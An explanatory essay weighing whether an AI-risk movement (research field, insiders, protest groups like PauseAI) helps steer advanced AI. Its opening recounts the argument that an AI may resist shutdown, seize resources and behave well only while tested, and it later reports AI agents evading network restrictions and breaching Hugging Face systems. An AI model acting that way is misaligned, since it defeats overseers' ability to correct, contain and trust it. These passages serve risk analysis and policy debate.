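# Does building a movement around AI risk help or hinder steering advanced AI?

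## What is meant by a movement and by steering AI

Some researchers, company founders and campaigners believe that AI systems could become better than people at reasoning and planning, escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. This idea predates the organisations devoted to it. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer.

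In September 2022, the AI researcher Sam Bowman set out the present form of the argument in a guide for newcomers. A system that pursues almost any goal hard enough has reason to prevent people from switching it off and to collect resources, since both make success more likely. It may know what people value but have no motive to act on it. It may also behave well during testing because it can tell that it cannot yet get its way, in which case good test results reassure developers more than they should. Bowman described a consensus in the field that the danger could become concrete within roughly 4 to 25 years, with a more than 10% chance of a global catastrophe. The field consists largely of people who joined because the argument persuaded them, so these estimates are better evidence of their conviction than of the size of the risk.

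Very few organisations decide how fast advanced AI systems arrive. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff on the donors and organisations that work on extreme AI risk, notes that private companies do the vast majority of AI research and development, and that a handful of them lead. Bowman saw two ways to avoid the danger. One was to halt development worldwide. The other was to find methods that keep AI systems working toward their operators' goals, get every group that could build such a system to use those methods, and govern the operators themselves. Researchers can look for the methods on their own. The other steps require someone to influence companies and governments that have their own plans, and that need is why people start to talk about a movement.

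### Three things called "the AI safety movement"

People use "a movement around AI risk" to mean a research community, a network of insiders in companies and governments, or a mass movement of citizens. Many people belong to more than one of these, but the three arose at different times, and evidence about one often doesn't apply to another. For example, the fact that a protest annoys voters is not a reason to oppose a research fellowship.

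The research community came first. In 2000 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in the same decade, and in 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, which drew on years of mailing-list arguments with people around MIRI. Critics faulted the two institutes because only a minority of their people had a background in technical AI research.

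Machine learning researchers joined in large numbers later. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) puts the formal start of the field in the mid-2010s. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped by turning the philosophers' worry into problems that a laboratory could work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists among them reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its makers measure success, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check.

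Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community from outside in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods for producing knowledge. They found that web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. Much of this activity developed outside universities. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias and loss of privacy, are mostly separate from this community and have often quarrelled with it.

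Two older social networks supplied many of the recruits. One is effective altruism, a philanthropic and social movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out where money and time do the most good. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer by the news agency AFP, traces its roots to the philosopher Peter Singer's claim in 1972 that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life. GiveWell, which rates charities by results, followed in 2007, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income, in 2009. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophes. AI gets the most emphasis, but global health has received much more of the money for years, as the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Effective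 altruism is therefore not the same thing as AI safety.

The rationalist community is a social group whose members try to apply explicit reasoning, with stated probabilities and bets, to everyday life and large questions. It formed around Yudkowsky in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Its members meet on LessWrong, a group blog and forum that grew from a series of his essays called "The Sequences". Many early arguments about AI risk first appeared there, and long-serving safety researchers often came to the subject through it. The two networks share many members.

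Insiders became a distinct force around 2015 and 2016. The entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit working on AI risk, and helped found OpenAI, then also a non-profit. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with others, each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, built an AI programme at the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had granted $330 million in the field by 2023 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. These people expected AI to improve gradually and thought the safety problem less hopeless than MIRI did, so working alongside the companies made sense to them.

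The circle is small. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, and now works there. She and her brother Dario co-founded the company after leaving OpenAI. Still, people disagree about who counts as a member, and Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism. Other insiders took jobs in government or at think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game".

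A mass movement is a group of ordinary citizens who publicly pressure governments and companies, and the one around AI risk dates only from 2023. In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the prominent researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Groups such as PauseAI held street protests. Campos and Schiff found that the resulting movement was very small and made up overwhelmingly of experts.

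That description is now dated. More than 300 people marched through London in February 2026, and hundreds marched again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. Still, the marches were small compared with a climate demonstration, and a union's endorsement is weak evidence that its members care about the issue. For *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026), Pho met a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Pho saw a gap between how urgent advocates say the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures.

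Movement-building is any deliberate effort to increase the number of people who share a cause, the money or posts they hold, or how well they are organised. Field-building is the professional kind, which uses courses, fellowships, grants and career advice to bring researchers and policy staff into the work. It may add a hundred specialists who are unknown to voters. Organising protests is also movement-building, but even a large protest may not add anyone who can evaluate a model.

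### What counts as steering

Steering advanced AI means changing how companies build the most capable systems, how fast they build them, or under what rules, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Examples include a law passing or failing, a company changing a practice or delaying a release, developers adopting a research method, or a new competitor emerging.

Drawing attention to an AI risk is not enough to count as steering AI. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes how campaigners and AI researchers worked for a ban on weapons that select and kill targets without human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013, and by the end of that year the parties to a United Nations weapons convention had agreed to consider the subject. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 open letter. Seven years after the campaign began, there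 was no ban. Belfield fairly counts a place on the international agenda as an achievement, but it is not steering unless somebody builds the weapons differently or decides not to build them.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, is a clearer example, although catastrophic risk was not the issue. The contract became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June the company said it would not renew it. The demand was specific, and the employees making it had skills that Google could not easily replace. But the success was narrow. In August employees learned of a secret project to build a censored search engine for China, and two of them complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

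Laws can be just as fragile. Transformer credits insiders with a part in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which included transparency rules, but President Trump later rescinded it. Research methods have a different weakness, because developers can ignore them even while researchers cite them for years. MIRI's vocabulary, including "alignment" (getting a system to act on human goals and values) and "corrigibility" (its acceptance of human correction), spread through the field, but widespread use of these terms does not mean that developers train their systems differently.

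People who agree on every fact about the new competitor, Anthropic, can still disagree about whether it helped or did harm. Its defenders regard it as more careful than rivals such as Meta, while critics within the same community hold that OpenAI and Anthropic did the most to speed up the AI race. Either outcome counts as steering, so a movement could steer AI a great deal and still make matters worse.

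### Why the question is hard to settle

Nobody can observe a world in which the movement never existed. Effective altruists have thought about this problem more than most donors, since they judge a grant by what it adds beyond what would have happened anyway. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research, a grant to an eleventh may add very little, however good the work.

It is hard to agree on how to apply the idea, which Campos and Schiff illustrate with the dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the funds elsewhere, and that the grant may have gained more influence for safety. These two replies are in tension, because the easier the money was to replace, the less leverage it probably gave the donor.

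Recruitment figures have the same gap. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses raised each of those people's chance of joining by only about 10 percentage points, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. But the 10 points are an assumption, and if the increase were only 1 point, the credit would fall to about ten careers. A count of careers also doesn't show whether the work did good. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the community, closed one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether the programme's effect had been positive or negative, given the opportunities it had offered for speeding up AI.

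Environmental campaigners can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, but people trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened have no comparable measure. Every year without a catastrophe could mean either that they prevented one or that there was none to prevent.

The movement's effects are hard to separate from those of other events in the same years. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement all came in the months after ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation, while technology companies were investing heavily in it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal testing and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a legislator took up AI safety afterwards, the break-in and ten years of earlier advocacy quite possibly both contributed, in proportions that no one can measure.

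The sources also have ties to the movement they describe. 80,000 Hours recruits for the field whose growth it describes. Belfield was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge when he wrote, and held a fellowship at one of the new centres he lists among the community's achievements. A researcher at an effective altruism conference told AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously.

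Opponents make nearly the same claim in a different tone. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior figures in the Trump administration turned on effective altruism in September 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Stanford Review, a student publication, alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that the network had planned the push for a slowdown. Much of its evidence is shared employers, donors and forum accounts, which can show that people know one another but not what they caused.

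Members and enemies agree that the movement is powerful, but their agreement should carry little weight because both have reasons to exaggerate. Members need recruits and donations, and enemies need someone to blame. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics of the administration's campaign explained it instead as a distraction from growing public concern about AI. That concern may owe little to any network.

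### Four questions for every case

The record still has some use. In some cases both the demand and the response are dated, and some organisations wrote down their aims before they had anything to defend. Four questions make it possible to compare cases.

- What did the network supply? Money, staff, ideas, introductions and draft laws all count, provided that they came from the network and not from a company's ordinary business or from public alarm after an accident.
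- What changed as a result? The answer should name a law, a practice, a release, a method or a competitor, and say who else might have brought about the same change, and how much later.
- What happened to the research or the aim? An organisation may drift towards whatever its funders or employers like. It may also change course for good reasons, as MIRI did when it gave up trying to hasten AGI, so a change of aim is not by itself a sign of decay.
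- What opposition did it create? Investors and AI executives put more than $100 million into a group of political committees to back candidates who favour the industry, and they had financial reasons to fight regulation whether or not a movement existed. Only the opposition that would not have formed otherwise belongs on the movement's account.

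## Why some say influence over AI needs a movement, and why others disagree

People who want a movement around AI risk make two arguments. The supply argument is that influence takes trained people, money and trusted positions, and someone has to assemble these before a government or company makes a big decision. This mostly supports field-building. The demand argument is that a legislator can believe everything experts tell her about AI risk and still do nothing, because her voters don't care enough to reward her for acting. This supports a mass movement. Someone can consistently accept one argument and reject the other.

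### Preparing before the decisive moment

Governments often make large decisions in a hurry, after an accident or a scandal. An official who needs a rule drafted that week can only turn to people who already know the subject. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to work on the most capable general-purpose AI, applies the same reasoning to the public. It uses the writers Mark and Paul Engler's term "moment of the whirlwind" for a sudden, short surge of participation far beyond a movement's regular members. During such a surge, politicians consider things they would normally refuse. PauseAI argues that a movement can use such a moment only if it already has organisers, local groups and a clear demand.

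Recruiting can also multiply effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher gives up a year of her own work to recruit, and that three people join the field and stay for four years each. Her year of recruiting has added twelve years of work. If two of the three would have joined anyway, it has added only four. If, in addition, the decisive moment comes just a year after they join, it has added one year of a beginner's work, and she would have contributed more by continuing her own research. The case for recruiting is therefore weaker the sooner dangerous AI is expected, and many people in the field expect it soon.

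PauseAI aims to grow by turning recruits into recruiters, an approach it calls recursive organising and traces to Ella Baker's work in the US civil rights movement. The leader of a local group teaches members to do the work, then helps the best of them lead their own groups. This growth slows as a movement runs out of people to recruit, but PauseAI thinks it is far from that point. It expects most recruits to come through friends, and cites the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising.

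That finding helps PauseAI less than it seems to, because friends tend to resemble each other. A group that recruits through friends can grow for years without reaching the voters it wants to represent. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a March 2026 protest in San Francisco where most marchers were men and nearly all were white. PauseAI's chief executive is more than 80% confident that ten times the group's current resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. He gave that estimate in an appeal for funds, and nobody has yet built an AI risk movement of that size.

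### Why a persuaded legislator may do nothing

PauseAI explains the demand argument with a story about an imaginary member of the European Parliament. An expert from ControlAI, an organisation that briefs politicians on extinction risk, gives her an excellent presentation, and she more or less believes it. But acting on it would use up political capital, start a fight with an industry that her own government is courting, and put her ahead of colleagues who would rather wait. Her constituents write to her about other things, and she files the briefing away. PauseAI then imagines the same meeting after six months in which many constituents have told her that they care about AI and will remember it at the next election. The expert says the same things, but she now has enough public support to agree.

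The story has a weak parallel in a real event. At a conference that PauseAI held in Brussels in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support. Her remark fits the argument, but it could also be a polite way to decline.

Evidence from Britain points partly the other way. According to Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, ControlAI used cold emails to reach and brief more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. That many would not have signed up if most legislators did nothing until voters pressed them, so PauseAI's account understates what briefings can do. But a politician risks very little by lending their name to a campaign and much more by voting for a law that the industry and the party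 leadership oppose, and ControlAI's figures don't show how many of the 112 would cast that vote.

PauseAI's chief executive, who used to work in quantitative finance, uses the example of fund managers to explain why politicians keep their concerns private. A fund manager who loses money along with everyone else can blame the market and keep his clients, but one who loses money alone has no such excuse. Politicians face the same asymmetry, since being early and wrong hurts a career more than being wrong alongside others. On this view, a march is useful even if it persuades no one who watches it, because a visible movement makes it less risky for some politicians to say what they already think.

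### An example with invented numbers

Surveys usually measure whether people agree with a position, but politicians also need to know how many people will change their vote over it. The following numbers are invented.

A district has 100,000 voters, and its representative must decide whether to support a bill that would slow the development of advanced AI. The bill is favoured by 75% of her voters and opposed by 25%, but only 1% will decide their vote on this issue. The rest will vote on prices, health care or party loyalty. If that 1% split the same way as everyone else, she gains 750 votes by supporting the bill and loses 250, a net gain of 500. But an industry group has promised to spend money against anyone who supports the bill, and she expects its advertisements, which won't mention AI, to lose her 1,500 votes. Supporting the bill would therefore leave her 1,000 votes worse off, even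 though most of her voters favour it.

Campaigners can try to change either number.

| Voters who favour the bill | Voters who decide on this issue | Net votes from supporting it | Net votes after the advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1% | +500 | −1,000 |
| 85% | 1% | +700 | −800 |
| 75% | 4% | +2,000 | +500 |

Her net gain in votes is the number of voters, times the share who vote based on the issue, times the gap between the share in favour and the share against. Persuading another 10,000 people to agree would bring her 200 votes. Even if every voter in the district favoured the bill, she would gain 1,000 votes and still be worse off overall. Getting another 3% of voters to vote based on the issue would bring her 1,500. With these numbers, the bill starts to benefit her when 3% of voters vote based on the issue.

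This is what people mean by saying AI safety lacks salience, the weight an issue carries in people's votes. The example is simplified. People who vote on a single issue rarely divide like everyone else, and if the 1% were mostly workers building data centres, a politician would lose votes by supporting a popular bill even without the advertisements. Politicians also act on what they believe about their voters, so 4% who say nothing may have no more effect than 1%. This is why PauseAI wants a constituency that politicians can "see and count".

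An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes such a mismatch in the European Union, where lawmakers delayed and slimmed down key provisions of the AI Act despite public concern. Low salience would explain this well, but so would industry lobbying, and the two would be hard to tell apart from outside.

### How much the public could do

80,000 Hours says that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. It argues that if the issue became that important, and governments knew, the public as a whole would probably have more influence than the AI companies.

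The reasoning is that the race depends on few people and places. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligent AI, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. A US government that made stopping the race its top priority would therefore have little trouble doing so. But 80,000 Hours thinks AI risk would have to be the country's top concern, or perhaps its second or third. The representative in the example above changed her mind at 3% of voters, far short of that level, so a movement might win a modest law quite early and still be nowhere near strong enough to stop the race.

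According to 80,000 Hours, politicians also fear blame, especially for a disaster they were warned about. This gives briefings some value even when voters are quiet, since a legislator who has heard the warning can't later claim ignorance. It may also help explain why so many British lawmakers publicly backed ControlAI's campaign.

Movement-builders disagree about how citizens should try to influence politicians. PauseAI relies on a model by the sociologist Charles Tilly, in which political leaders take notice of a movement when its members appear worthy, united, numerous and committed. The group doesn't mind if people send many unpolished letters, because it thinks politicians judge letters by their volume and the effort behind them. It has built a tool for sending a personalised email in under a minute. 80,000 Hours values effort much more than volume. It cites surveys in which over 90%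 of US congressional staff said that a constituent's visit or personalised email would help to sway an undecided member, and warns that form letters count for much less. Staff can only report what they think sways their bosses. Still, an email that takes a minute to send shows little commitment, and AI-written mail will make it show even less.

### What PauseAI thinks a pause would take

The group wants a treaty that stops anyone from training the most capable systems, with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. It lists five conditions:

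1. a public mandate so visible that signing the treaty would help a leader politically;
2. enough agreement among experts and officials that pausing is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying outside the treaty unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action.

PauseAI believes it can contribute the public mandate, the political will and the readiness for a crisis. It leaves expert agreement and the technical framework mainly to others. This division of labour follows a scheme by Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist who argued that lasting movements need people in four roles. Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Reformers work inside institutions, where they brief officials and draft policy, as ControlAI and MIRI do. Rebels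 use defiance to force an issue onto the agenda. Change agents organise citizens into groups and coalitions, and PauseAI claims this last role for itself. It marches as rebels do, but says it does so to show how many people care.

PauseAI concedes that Moyer's scheme is a rule of thumb. More damagingly, it also concedes that governments reached earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. It replies that companies and states have far stronger reasons to press on with AI, so more pressure is necessary this time. That is plausible, but it means the claim that AI needs a mass movement rests on an argument about incentives, with no previous treaty to support it.

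The plan also has a gap, because the salience argument depends on competitive elections, and China, whose participation PauseAI regards as essential, doesn't hold them. PauseAI hopes that local groups in many countries will weaken the belief that the other side will never stop, but in mid-2026 it had no organised presence in Asia. 80,000 Hours proposes that a worried US government could influence China through technical briefings, trade concessions and threats, with sabotage as a last resort. Voters who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast have not endorsed sabotage, and a movement that had their support might lose it over that proposal.

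### Demands that change and success that nobody can see

In September 2025 the AI policy commentator Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that trying to build a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He thinks safety advocates benefit from experts' credibility with officials and the public's existing support for regulation in general, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

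He argues that few people will give up their weekends over technical claims about loss of control, so organisers have to draw on fear of unemployment, environmental worries, dislike of technology companies and anger about inequality. The people who join therefore have many different motives, and a specific demand holds them together. Members measure success by progress on that demand, and when leaders change it, some members feel betrayed and the movement splits.

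For AI this is a serious problem, because the useful demands keep changing. Which laws would reduce the risk depends on how good Chinese models are and on how much computing power companies use to train a model compared with running it. Leicht argues that a movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around special rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, would have an unworkable demand today. He compares it with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one policy. Their energy didn't transfer to other causes afterwards, as the weak results of the UK Independence Party showed. Safety advocates can ask for transparency rules and whistleblower protection without much risk of being wrong, but few people will march for those.

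PauseAI agrees that a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies and needs one clear demand. It chose a pause, which depends less on technical detail than a threshold does, and says it would support a better measure if one appeared. Leicht's point about betrayal applies to that promise, because people who had spent three years marching for a pause might not follow their leaders to, say, a licensing scheme.

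PauseAI also says that its constituency would help any serious safety policy. Leicht counters that a policy organisation that points to a movement is telling a politician that these voters will reward her for a particular law. The less closely the law matches what the marchers want, the less she will believe this. She may prefer a different law that satisfies the public demand for "AI regulation" but does little about catastrophic risk.

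This dispute depends on how much harm a wrong law does. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, holds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little, and that badly aimed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. If she is right, a movement stuck on an outdated demand is still useful, because almost any obstacle to AI development helps.

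Her conclusion follows only for someone who already thinks the danger is great and near. It also assumes that bad rules slow the dangerous work. Leicht gives the counterexample of a company that might stop releasing its most advanced models and use them only internally. Campaigners could celebrate this as a victory, although outsiders would know less about the models and the company could keep using them in its own research. Grace's argument works better for a general halt, which is less likely to miss its target, than for the partial measures legislatures usually pass.

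Leicht thinks such changes are even harder for an AI movement because it has no measure of success. Once seat belts have done what they can, road safety campaigners can point to the remaining deaths to show members why the campaign should move on to car design or speed limits. The leaders of an AI movement would have to ask members to trust them each time they changed course.

This objection is weaker against PauseAI because it demands something as large as a treaty, and everyone would know whether governments had signed one. But a movement might have to survive many years before that, and in the meantime it can count only members, emails and press reports, which measure its size. If organisers start working to raise those numbers, the movement can grow without making anyone safer.

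### Takeover by more popular causes

If many members joined because of jobs or the environment, and the leaders can't give them a convincing safety demand, the members may follow their original concerns. The movement that safety advocates built would then serve other people's goals. Leicht expects the pull of those concerns to grow as the 2028 US election approaches, since they are easier to explain than AI safety and more useful to politicians.

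PauseAI defends itself through organisational rules. Its national groups adopt a common charter and code of conduct, and they use the name under a licence that the central organisation can withdraw. Local groups pass important press requests up the organisation. The group says it keeps its distance from general anti-AI feeling. These rules can stop a rogue chapter from speaking for PauseAI, but they can't control what supporters care about or stop them from leaving for a louder campaign with a simpler message. PauseAI itself also uses more popular concerns to attract people. One of its 2026 campaigns, titled "AI is not just coming for your job", started with unemployment and moved on to extinction.

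The group organised its London march of February 2026 together with groups that focus on present harms. It says that people who had come because of those harms also settled on a pause when they discussed their demands afterwards, which is the opposite of a takeover. However, this account comes from one of the organisers, and the people it describes had just spent an afternoon marching among placards demanding a pause, which may have swayed them.

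Other movement-builders think Leicht fears losing something that safety advocates never had. Transformer reported that existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told the magazine that Congress will legislate on AI regardless and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. If safety advocates stay away, their concerns will be missing. He sees job losses and surveillance as symptoms of a deeper problem, a small group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account.

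The climate movement offers some support for a broad coalition. A climate campaigner told Transformer that a jumble of tactics, from street protest to shareholder activism, works because everyone involved wants to slow and reverse global warming. People who worry about AI have less of a shared goal. A union might accept retraining money and job guarantees in exchange for letting development continue, and a parent might be satisfied with age limits on chatbots. Neither concession would address the risk of a system escaping human control. The coalition would be strong while its members wanted AI to slow down, but it would be likely to split when companies offered some of them what they wanted.

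### Whether organised support discredits real support

Leicht's most original argument is that a movement could discredit public support that already exists. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. He credits genuine opposition among ordinary people, to which the ban's supporters had no good answer. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, he argues, the ban's supporters could have dismissed every phone call as part of a paid campaign. This is usually called astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign organised from above as spontaneous public feeling.

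Movement-builders reply that votes count no matter who motivated the voters. Leicht thinks this misunderstands how politicians read a protest. The 5,000 people in a campaign matter to a senator mainly as a sign that many more feel the same way but stayed at home. If she learns that an organisation recruited those 5,000 and placed them where she would notice, she can infer little from them about anyone else. She may even start to distrust people who had no contact with the organisation.

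Leicht is right about the sign but less convincing about the votes. In the invented district above, the 4% of voters who decide on AI have the same effect on the result whatever their reasons. Opinion polls also let politicians check whether a movement reflects a wider mood. Leicht's argument is strongest when the movement is small and well funded, because its members are then too few to matter as voters and easy to connect to a donor. PauseAI is small but poor. It has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and unpaid volunteers do most of its work. It wants more money, but every large grant would make the accusation easier to believe.

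Opponents may also make the accusation no matter what safety advocates do. Critics of effective altruism in September 2026 pointed to shared donors and employers, which would have been visible even without street protests. Supporters of a movement similarly argue that moderation won no goodwill for SB 1047, a fairly mild California bill that AI companies fought hard and the governor vetoed in 2024.

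Grace rejects the idea that involving the public is dangerous. She finds that some people around her treat the public as a wild god that is dangerous to wake. Leicht's fears are more specific, and his alternative still gives the public a role.

He prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency on a particular issue. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy organisation that made progress by working on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Other groups could represent workers or artists. Such a group has a stable demand that its members understand, so it is harder to take over. If it misbehaves, fewer people will blame AI safety organisations. These groups could support safety measures one political fight at a time.

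Leicht's proposal resembles McCoy's coalition. Both men want to rely on people who have their own reasons to restrain AI companies, and they differ mainly on whether those people should unite in one movement. The drawback of Leicht's version is that a youth group that has won a law on abusive images has no particular reason to use its influence to prevent loss of control. Narrow groups may be safe allies on laws that serve both causes, but they are unlikely to campaign for an international pause.

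### Do radical groups help or hurt moderate ones?

Leicht also fears guilt by association. Few people have followed the expert debate about AI risk, so a protest may be the first they hear of it, and opponents will blame everyone in the field for the protest's worst moments. He accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. But he says this happens only when the public sees the moderates as clearly separate, and he doubts the public would see them that way in AI, where the same donors may fund both. He cites no study for this condition, but two studies of other causes partly test it.

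*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. The researchers traced the increase to contrast, because the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison and participants identified with it more easily.

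Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, an environmental group with much milder methods, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and to support it more. The increase was small, and the study had no comparison group that the news had not reached. A United Nations climate summit took place in the same weeks, so the protests may not account for the whole increase.

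The evidence shows that moderates can gain when they are visibly separate from radicals, but neither study tests Leicht's condition. In both, the radical and moderate groups had different names and methods, and people could easily tell them apart. To test his condition, researchers would have to make the groups harder to distinguish, for instance by telling some participants that one donor paid for both, and then see whether the benefit disappeared. The contrast explanation does make his condition plausible, since people can't compare two groups that they take for one. The evidence also concerns the public's support for organisations, while Leicht is at least as worried about officials, who know more about who funds whom.

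AI groups do not divide neatly into separate camps. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at the San Francisco protest of March 2026, although PauseAI classes MIRI among the reformers who work inside institutions. The next month someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, Transformer reported, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, as its rules required, but those rules could not keep the suspect's messages out of the news coverage.

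Transformer argues that organising gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism, which also warned of disaster, produced less violence against oil executives than one might have feared. The comparison is reasonable but loose, since nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the activism. Safety organisations behave as though Leicht were right about association. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories.

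## The argument that a movement captures its own research agenda

Leicht's objections concern a movement's effects on voters and politicians, but an older objection concerns its effects on the people inside it. A research community that sets out to prevent a catastrophe soon needs salaries, offices and recruits, and it may start choosing research that helps secure them. Agenda capture occurs when funders, employers or the need to survive determine what people study, rather than the problem itself. This can happen without anyone intending it, so critics can make the charge while agreeing that most AI safety researchers mean well.

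### How organisations drift

In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels described how Germany's Social Democrats preached equality while a small group of paid officials ran the party. He thought any large organisation would end up this way. In his account, the work takes full-time specialists, who soon know far more than ordinary members and control the party's money and newspapers, and most members are happy to let them run things. Since the officials depend on the party for their living, they avoid anything that might endanger it. If Michels was right, a few senior people in a research movement will set its priorities, newcomers will defer to them, and the leaders will avoid research that could cost the movement its funding.

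In 1940, the American sociologist Robert Merton described how bureaucrats who follow a rule because it serves some purpose come to follow it even when it defeats that purpose. He called this the displacement of goals, and sociologists now use "goal displacement" for any case where an organisation comes to serve its own procedures or survival instead of its founding aim. Researchers are prone to it when they can't measure what they care about. A team might start by using a test score as a rough sign that a model is safe, and end up working to improve the score.

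In 1949, Philip Selznick described how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency created to develop a poor river valley, protected itself from local opponents by letting the region's agricultural colleges and farm organisations run its farm programme. In exchange for this protection, the agency gave up much of its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs in public hands, and its help went mainly to better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation. An AI safety group that needs access to a company's models could make a similar trade by quietly dropping the questions the company dislikes.

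Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that while some movement organisations grow comfortable and cautious, others split, merge, collapse or become more radical. They expected groups that demand a lot from their members to be less likely to grow cautious than groups that demand little, but more likely to split. AI safety has changed in several of these ways at once. MIRI gave up its original aim and grew more alarmed, people who left OpenAI founded a competitor, and some advocates took jobs at AI companies while others joined street protests. Capture is therefore only one possible outcome, and anyone who alleges it needs evidence about how researchers choose their topics.

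### Small choices that narrow a field

AI safety is a network of many organisations with no central committee. If anything captures its agenda, it probably does so through thousands of separate decisions about money, training, jobs and publication.

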